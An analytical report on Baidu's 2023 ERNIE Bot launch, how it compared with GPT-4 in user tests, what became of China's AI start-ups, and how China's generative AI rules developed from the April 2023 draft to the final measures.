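Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 per cent on the day of the launch and closed 6.4 per cent lower, which took about $3 billion off the company's value. News reports at the time cited both percentages, but the closing figure is the better measure of the day's loss. Investors were reacting to a presentation and hadn't used the product. On Friday, as the first users described their experiences, the shares rebounded 15.7 per cent, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. That put them about 8 per cent above their level before the launch.

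Few people could use ERNIE Bot at first. Baidu gave invitation codes to a first group of users, mostly from the more than 650 partners it had signed up since February. The reviewer whose video Ding translated singled out one partner, the Shaolin Temple, which had announced that Baidu's technology would make it "intelligent". Baidu said that 30,000 businesses applied for access to the underlying model within two hours, and 75,000 by the next day. Applying didn't commit them to buying anything, so these numbers show curiosity more than demand. Baidu didn't open the bot to everyone until August 31, AFP (2023) reported.

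### What Baidu said it had added

Baidu (2023) listed six techniques in its press release. Two of them, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, are the steps OpenAI had described for ChatGPT. A third, prompt learning, covers ways of phrasing tasks so that a pre-trained model can do them. Baidu presented the other three, knowledge enhancement, retrieval augmentation and dialogue augmentation, as its own strengths.

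Knowledge enhancement draws on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a novel and its author. A language model learns such facts only indirectly, by predicting text, and can easily get them wrong, as ChatGPT did when it placed Jin Yong's ancestral home in Hunan. Training on the graph should make the model's answers more reliable. According to Gasgoo's *Baidu officially unveils ERNIE Bot AI chatbot*, Baidu cited 550 billion facts in its graph, alongside trillions of web pages.

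With retrieval augmentation, the system searches for material relevant to a question and gives both to the model, which can then answer about events after its training ended. This is an obvious technique for a search company, and there is some evidence that it worked. *Baidu’s ChatGPT alternative gets positive reviews for handling of Chinese translations* (Feng, 2023) describes a trial in which the news portal Sina asked ERNIE Bot for the next day's weather and got a forecast that roughly matched a weather app's, whereas ChatGPT's information stopped in 2021.

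The press release doesn't explain dialogue augmentation, which was presumably meant to help the bot follow a conversation. It did not impress the reviewer in ChinAI.

### The test that ChinAI translated

差评君, or "Mr Bad Review", set out to test six abilities: understanding meaning, continuing a conversation, logic, writing code, playing a character, and mathematics. He chose GPT-4 as the opponent and called it formidable. It was a harder comparison than most people would have made, because only paying subscribers could then use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, while everyone else had GPT-3.5.

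He first tested whether the models understood meaning, asking if Mum and Dad getting married would count as marriage between close relatives. ERNIE Bot recited the Chinese law against marrying within three generations and warned of genetic disease, which was on topic but missed the question. GPT-4 answered that it didn't count because the parents were not related by blood.

Next the reviewer asked what he should do, given that his parents hadn't invited him to their wedding. ERNIE Bot answered as if he had been alive at the time, and its advice was reasonable on that assumption. GPT-4 answered as if he had not yet been born, but still consoled him. He found neither answer satisfactory and asked directly whether he had been born before the wedding. ERNIE Bot replied that, as a language model, it had no consciousness and couldn't predict things that had not happened, then returned to the law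 on marrying relatives. GPT-4 replied that if his parents were expecting a baby before they married, he would already have been born by the wedding. The reviewer gave GPT-4 the point for following the conversation. It had done so, but its answer was also wrong, because a pregnant bride usually gives birth after the wedding.

To test coding, the reviewer asked ERNIE Bot to write 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together, in JavaScript. The result looked wrong to him, so he had ChatGPT check it. ChatGPT found and corrected errors, but according to its reply, even the corrected program lacked the logic of 2048. This check wasn't independent, because ChatGPT was the other chatbot in the comparison. The translation also doesn't show GPT-4 writing the game itself. GPT-4 succeeded in this round on a different task, writing an expression for the video-effects program After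 Effects that bends a straight line into a wave. One of the reviewer's engineers ran the expression, and it worked.

ERNIE Bot was weakest at keeping track of a conversation. It brought up a question about dolphins, then lost track of it two messages later despite the reviewer's hints. He said his other trials went the same way and concluded that it essentially couldn't hold a continuous conversation. It also played characters poorly, although it called this ability very important for a large model when he later asked. It stopped playing a cat by the second message, while ChatGPT could apparently stay in the role for as long as the user wanted. Its replies as his mother were stiff and lacked feeling.

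English readers can check only part of the reviewer's verdict that GPT-4 won in essentially every respect, because Ding's full translation stops about halfway, before the mathematics, and includes no separate round on logic. The test was also one man's work. He chose the questions because they were awkward and seems to have tried most of them only once. A failure as plain as the dolphin conversation is still informative, but the size of the gap is harder to judge from a video like this. The reviewer described it differently in a Weibo post under the same name, quoted by Business Recorder. There he compared ERNIE Bot with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also used OpenAI's technology, and wrote that the gap was "not insanely big" and that ERNIE did better on certain questions.

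Other testers were kinder, but agreed with parts of his account. A user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu gave ERNIE Bot 65 out of 100 and GPT-4 90, in a post that The China Project summarized. This user also found ERNIE Bot's code rudimentary, and Sina thought ChatGPT wrote better code, so that weakness is fairly well established. The Zhihu user disagreed with him about memory, reporting that the bot did remember its earlier answers. Perhaps it did so in some conversations and not others.

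The Zhihu user thought ERNIE Bot was even better at mathematics than GPT-3.5. A trial in Zhang (2023), in *Baidu's ERNIE*, is consistent with this. The Beijing firm AI Era gave the bot the chickens and rabbits puzzle again, with 10 heads and 18 legs. Ten animals must have at least 20 legs, and ERNIE Bot replied that the numbers seemed wrong, while ChatGPT tended to answer such questions anyway. Another blogger, whom Feng cites, had ERNIE Bot and GPT-4 translate lines from Shakespeare and Robert Frost, and preferred ERNIE Bot's Chinese. GPT-4 was better at translating from Chinese into English.

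Together, the trials indicate that ERNIE Bot was clearly worse than GPT-4 and probably closer to the older ChatGPT, with some advantages in Chinese and in current information. This conclusion is more modest than either Robin Li's or the video's.

### Could it succeed at home anyway?

ERNIE Bot didn't have to beat GPT-4 to find customers in China, where OpenAI offered no service. Ding thought Baidu's early start was crucial. He told The China Project that much of the skill in training large models is tacit knowledge, which a company builds up over years of practice. The reporter suggested that censorship and ChatGPT's general faults might hardly matter for specific business uses, and Ding agreed. "Maybe you only need to commercialize the technology in certain sectors," he said. The investment firm Leonis Capital similarly argued that a weaker model with plenty of data from one industry often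 works better in that industry than a stronger general model.

On March 27 Baidu presented Wenxin Qianfan, a platform for companies that wanted to use ERNIE Bot's model in government, finance, e-commerce or travel. TechNode (2023) reported that Baidu had planned a public event but changed it at the last minute to a closed meeting with clients, where it gave a live demonstration. Baidu's price was about 15 per cent lower than OpenAI's price for ChatGPT's model. Ding also saw an obstacle here. Businesses that don't train their own models need to rent them through the cloud, and Chinese businesses used cloud computing much less than American ones.

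The case for Baidu is weaker now, because the advantage of its early start lasted less than two years. Baidu did improve the bot. Fortune (2023) reported that in October 2023 Robin Li demonstrated a new version live, said it matched GPT-4 and claimed 45 million users. But in February 2025 Baidu announced that it would make ERNIE Bot free from April, and *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (Lim, 2025) described this as an attempt to catch up with competitors.

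Ding's point about sectors has held up much better. Huxiu's *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了？* (2026), an article about who earns the money from large models, reports that the Chinese industry's biggest source of revenue is custom installation for government bodies, state-owned companies and other large firms that want to keep their data on their own servers. It describes iFlytek and Zhipu as good at this. The work is expensive because each project needs its own tuning and support, and each project brings in money only once.

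### What became of the start-ups

Wang Huiwen's attempt at a Chinese OpenAI lasted about four months as an independent company. In June 2023 Meituan agreed to buy it for $285 million, paying $234 million in cash and taking on about $50 million in debt. Lu and Lv (2023) reported in *China's Meituan Buys Co-Founder's AI Startup for USD285 Million* that the start-up held about $285 million in cash. Meituan therefore paid roughly nothing for the staff and technology. Three years later Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which Ding lists as the first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips, though it isn't clear whether Wang's start-up contributed to it.

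Kai-Fu Lee's project became 01.AI, one of six companies that the Chinese press calls the "six little tigers" of large models. By August 2026 their businesses had become very different, according to *AI六小虎的分水岭* by the technology investor 凌霄 (2026). 01.AI sells systems of AI agents to businesses. Baichuan has concentrated on medicine, and StepFun on models that handle images and sound as well as text. Moonshot still competes on general models, and raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

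The remaining two, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by August 6 Zhipu's shares stood 835 per cent above their issue price. Both companies are older than the rush of 2023. Zhipu had already helped to build GLM-130B before ChatGPT came out. Their success is therefore weak evidence that starting a company in the excitement of that spring was a good idea. It is also a long way from profit. 凌霄 gives Zhipu's revenue for 2025 as 724 million yuan and its adjusted loss as 3.18 billion. (Huxiu's October article has revenue at about twice that, which would still be well short of the loss.)

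DeepSeek, the company that later did most to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI, hardly figured in the excitement. Neither the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker nor TechNode's list of founders included its parent, High-Flyer. DeepSeek now has the same difficulty as the others. In August 2026, Huxiu put the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, while DeepSeek alone was raising about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) for the second time. Many of the smaller companies from 2023 are gone. One of the articles that Ding offered his subscribers in mid-2026 is about why talented young researchers, including one of the developers of DeepSeek-V2, were choosing to work for big technology companies. One reason it gives is that the start-up boom of 2023 had collapsed.

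## How did the Chinese state respond, up to the draft rules of April 2023?

### Encouragement from Beijing and Shanghai

On February 13, 2023, the day Wang Huiwen announced his Chinese OpenAI, the city of Beijing published a white paper on AI, promising to help leading companies create "large models comparable to ChatGPT", in Zhang's translation for ChinaTalk. The city also wanted open-source frameworks for general-purpose models and a faster supply of training data. It had already given AI companies unconditional access to data from 115 city and district organizations, and to 15,880 public-sector datasets.

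Beijing has 29 per cent of China's AI companies, so its policy mattered more than most cities' would. But public-sector data was an odd choice for developing a chatbot. It might help a model imitate government notices, which ChatGPT already did well enough to fool people in Hangzhou, but it would probably do less to improve the model's conversation.

Ni Minjing, deputy director of Shanghai's education commission, wrote on February 9 that teaching had to change significantly because of ChatGPT and that schools should use such tools to improve it. At the time, people in Shanghai could not officially sign up for ChatGPT.

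National state media were less friendly. On February 20 they released a video claiming that US authorities could use ChatGPT to "spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion", according to CNN's *Chinese apps remove ChatGPT as global AI race heats up* (2023). As evidence, the video used the chatbot's answers about Xinjiang, which described mass detentions and forced labor that the Chinese government denies. China Daily wrote that ChatGPT's rise showed the need for "strict regulations".

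### The deep synthesis rules

A Chinese company that launched a chatbot in February 2023 was already subject to quite detailed rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for using AI to generate text, images, audio or video. The rules took effect in January 2023 and required companies to watermark what their systems generated and to make sure it didn't violate people's rights to their own likeness or harm the "nation's image" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Companies also had to pass a security self-assessment and file information about how they trained their algorithms in a government registry (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Huang and Curl, in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, also mention provisions on registering users' identities and keeping a database of undesirable inputs.

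### Cutting off ChatGPT

In the week of February 20, several of the WeChat mini-apps that let people in China use ChatGPT stopped offering it. Two of them, ChatGPTRobot and AIGC Chat Robot, cited a "violation of relevant laws and regulations" without specifying which ones. Two more cited changes in business or policy, and a fifth gave only "various reasons". CNN could not determine why the services had stopped.

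Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through other companies. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Business Post's *China tells big tech cos not to offer ChatGPT services* (2023) relays this report, including its claim that companies would have to report to regulators before launching similar services of their own. ThePrint relays a remark from the same report that users would inevitably ask about politics and platforms would be accountable for the answers.

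The closures are certain, and an order to Tencent and Ant is likely, though the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. Several Chinese and foreign publications reported such orders, and some of the reports later disappeared, according to Caixin's *China's AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot Ban* (2023). Censors may have disliked the story, or editors may have doubted it. Tencent had already been removing unauthorized copies of ChatGPT from WeChat, so some of the apps may have closed for that reason.

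Investors treated the news as bad for Chinese AI companies. On February 23, Hanwang Technology's shares fell 10 per cent and Haitian Ruisheng's 8.4 per cent. The removal of a foreign competitor would normally help such companies, so investors may have expected regulators to be just as strict with Chinese chatbots.

### What happened to ChatYuan

A Hangzhou company launched the chatbot ChatYuan on February 3. It went offline on February 9 with a notice saying it had violated existing regulations. A second notice referred to "system maintenance" and said the service would be back shortly, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023).

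Many users looked to screenshots for an explanation and concluded that ChatYuan had failed a political test. In one screenshot, the bot listed problems in China's economy, including a property bubble, and described the outlook as not optimistic. In another, reproduced by Taiwan News, it called Russia's actions in Ukraine a war of aggression.

Not all of ChatYuan's answers were disloyal, though. Taiwan News also has a screenshot in which ChatYuan praises Xi Jinping as "a great leader", and another tester found that it rejected a question about him for containing "rule-breaking terms". Its developers had evidently installed a keyword filter, which can block a leader's name but not a gloomy answer to an ordinary question about the economy. The filter also didn't block a joke based on a slogan from the protests against Covid controls. A user asked, "Say no to PCR tests, say yes to what?" and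 ChatYuan replied, "Yes to virus". The users' explanation is plausible, but the screenshots don't show which answer, if any, led to the suspension.

### Why the regulator wrote new rules

In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions to the April draft, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argued that the weakness of keyword filters was a problem for the whole censorship system. Censors were used to controlling searches and looking for forbidden terms in messages, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question almost instantly. Triolo thought the CAC, the internet regulator, therefore had to make companies deal with politics while developing their models.

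Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave a more bureaucratic explanation in the same collection. The deep synthesis rules covered almost exactly the same uses of AI as the draft, including text, but the CAC had designed them mainly for deepfakes and hadn't expected tens of millions of people to use chatbots. It could write new rules quickly by reusing tools such as the algorithm registry.

It isn't clear that ChinAI warned its readers of this. 差评君's test of ERNIE Bot, which Ding translated in part, is about the bot's abilities, and Ding's comments to journalists were about how Chinese companies would censor their models. The Nikkei report in February was a better guide, because it said companies would have to go to regulators before launching.

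### The draft of April 11

The CAC published its draft on the day Alibaba presented its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated all 21 articles in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The draft covers services offered to the public in mainland China that use AI to generate text, images, audio, video, code or similar content. A company that only supplies a model through an API for others to build on also counts as a provider and is responsible for the output as if it had produced the content itself.

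| Subject | What the draft required of providers |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Submit a security assessment to the CAC and file the algorithm in the registry |
| Content | Reflect "Socialist Core Values"; nothing that subverts state power, harms national unity or may upset economic or social order, among other bans |
| Accuracy | Generate only "true and accurate" content and take measures against false information |
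| Training data | Use lawful sources without infringing material; get consent for personal information or have another legal basis; ensure accuracy, objectivity and diversity |
| Human raters | Write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work |
| Users | Collect their real identities; protect what they type; guard against over-reliance and addiction |
| Bad answers | Filter them and, within three months, prevent repeats by retraining or similar methods |

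Existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information would determine most penalties. Where those laws did not cover a violation, regulators could issue warnings and order corrections. If a company refused to comply or the case was serious, regulators could suspend or end its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). Baidu could easily afford such a fine, but losing ERNIE Bot would have seriously hurt the company. The draft also allowed for criminal prosecution.

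### What Baidu would have had to do

If the draft had taken effect as written while ERNIE Bot was still available only by invitation, Baidu would have had to start with the training data to open it to everyone. *China's New AI Regulations* (Zhang, 2023) quotes a 2021 paper in which Baidu said the data for an earlier ERNIE model included encyclopedias, general web text and material from its own services, such as the question-and-answer site Zhidao and the discussion forum Tieba. Baidu would have had to remove anything that infringed copyright, find a legal basis for using any personal information and vouch for the accuracy of the rest, which nobody can do for years of forum posts.

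Baidu would also have needed written instructions for the people who rated the bot's answers, and a way of checking their work. It would then have had to train or filter the bot until it reliably avoided the forbidden subjects.

Under the draft, Baidu would then have had to send its security assessment to the CAC and file details such as the form of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report, according to Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling, who also wrote for DigiChina. The draft gave the CAC no deadline for replying and didn't explain what a company had to do to pass. Baidu would also have needed a sign-up process that collected real identities, a complaints procedure and labels on generated images, which would have been easy to add because its image generator already added watermarks.

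These duties would have continued after the launch. If a user had reported a factual error, Baidu would have had to filter out the answer and keep the model from repeating it. Baidu would have had three months to do any retraining.

Luo and Dan found it unclear whether "the public" included business customers. This mattered to Baidu because most of ERNIE Bot's first users came from its partner companies. If businesses counted, Baidu might already have been breaking the rules, and it would have been responsible for whatever its partners' products generated with the model.

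### Objections to the draft

Many critics thought the accuracy requirement was unrealistic. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out that language models learn patterns in text and have no separate way to check what is true. Chen also asked whether an incomplete answer would count as an untrue one. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) warned that companies might be unable to meet the requirement. No chatbot of the time could have complied, since even GPT-4 had got a simple question about a wedding and a pregnancy wrong in the test that ChinAI translated.

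The rules on training data could have done more lasting harm. Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought they might push Chinese developers to build better filters, but would more likely leave developers struggling to collect enough text to keep up with foreign competitors. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI services in China* (2023) made a similar argument about the cost of clearing rights to copyrighted material. Toner also objected to making a model's developer liable for everything its business customers did with it. She disclosed that she was then on the board of OpenAI, which sold its models to such customers. Her objection is still reasonable, because a developer can't control how another company designs its app.

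Irene Zhang reported that many lawyers in China doubted the CAC could enforce the draft as it stood. Her subtitle quotes the line "Let's just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity." Other Chinese commentators noted that the draft placed the burden on companies rather than users.

Rogier Creemers of Leiden University was calmer than most foreign critics. He wrote that the CAC had been issuing similar rules for other online content since 2014, and that Chinese companies would probably put their models into cars and household appliances, where people don't usually look for political opinions.

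Zhang suspected that the CAC would not enforce every article literally, though critics often assumed it would. She thought the three months allowed for retraining might let the CAC avoid shutting down too many products.

### What the final measures softened

The CAC took comments until May 10 and released the final version on July 13, this time jointly with six other national bodies, including the ministries responsible for science and industry. A day earlier, Premier Li Qiang had met the leading internet companies and encouraged them. Jia and Wang (2023) compared the two versions for Pekingnology in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*. The final measures exempted companies and research institutions that developed or used generative AI without offering it to the public, which settled Luo and Dan's question in favor of business services. Only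 services able to influence public opinion or "mobilize society" had to undergo the security assessment and file their algorithms, and the measures no longer explicitly required them to do so before launch. The strict accuracy rule became a duty to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable (quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*).

Some of these concessions were smaller than they looked. Jia and Wang welcomed the removal of the real-name requirement as a major step for privacy, but the deep synthesis rules already had provisions on registering users' identities. A company could also hardly claim that a chatbot open to everyone had no influence on public opinion. The ban on subversive content and the reference to socialist values stayed. Companies that served other businesses therefore gained the most, while Baidu still had to satisfy the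 regulator before it could offer ERNIE Bot to the public.

Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the measures do little to protect the Chinese public and serve partly to signal the state's support for the industry. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, she suggests that Chinese companies might even have an advantage over American and European ones, which faced more lawsuits and tougher regulators. Her argument fits the changes made between April and July much better than it fits the April draft.

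The measures took effect on August 15, and Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on August 31, five and a half months after its launch. The timing suggests Baidu had been waiting for the rules, though it had also been improving the bot.

The measures probably still govern public chatbots in 2026. JD Supra's *DeepSeek and China's AI Regulatory Landscape*, from 2025, calls them a core document. Regulators have since worked on more specific rules, including some for AI companions. Ding covered the companion rules in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* and argues there that foreigners underestimate how often Chinese companies push back against regulation. One of his examples is a proposed blacklist of training-data sources, which was in an initial version of the requirements but not in later drafts.
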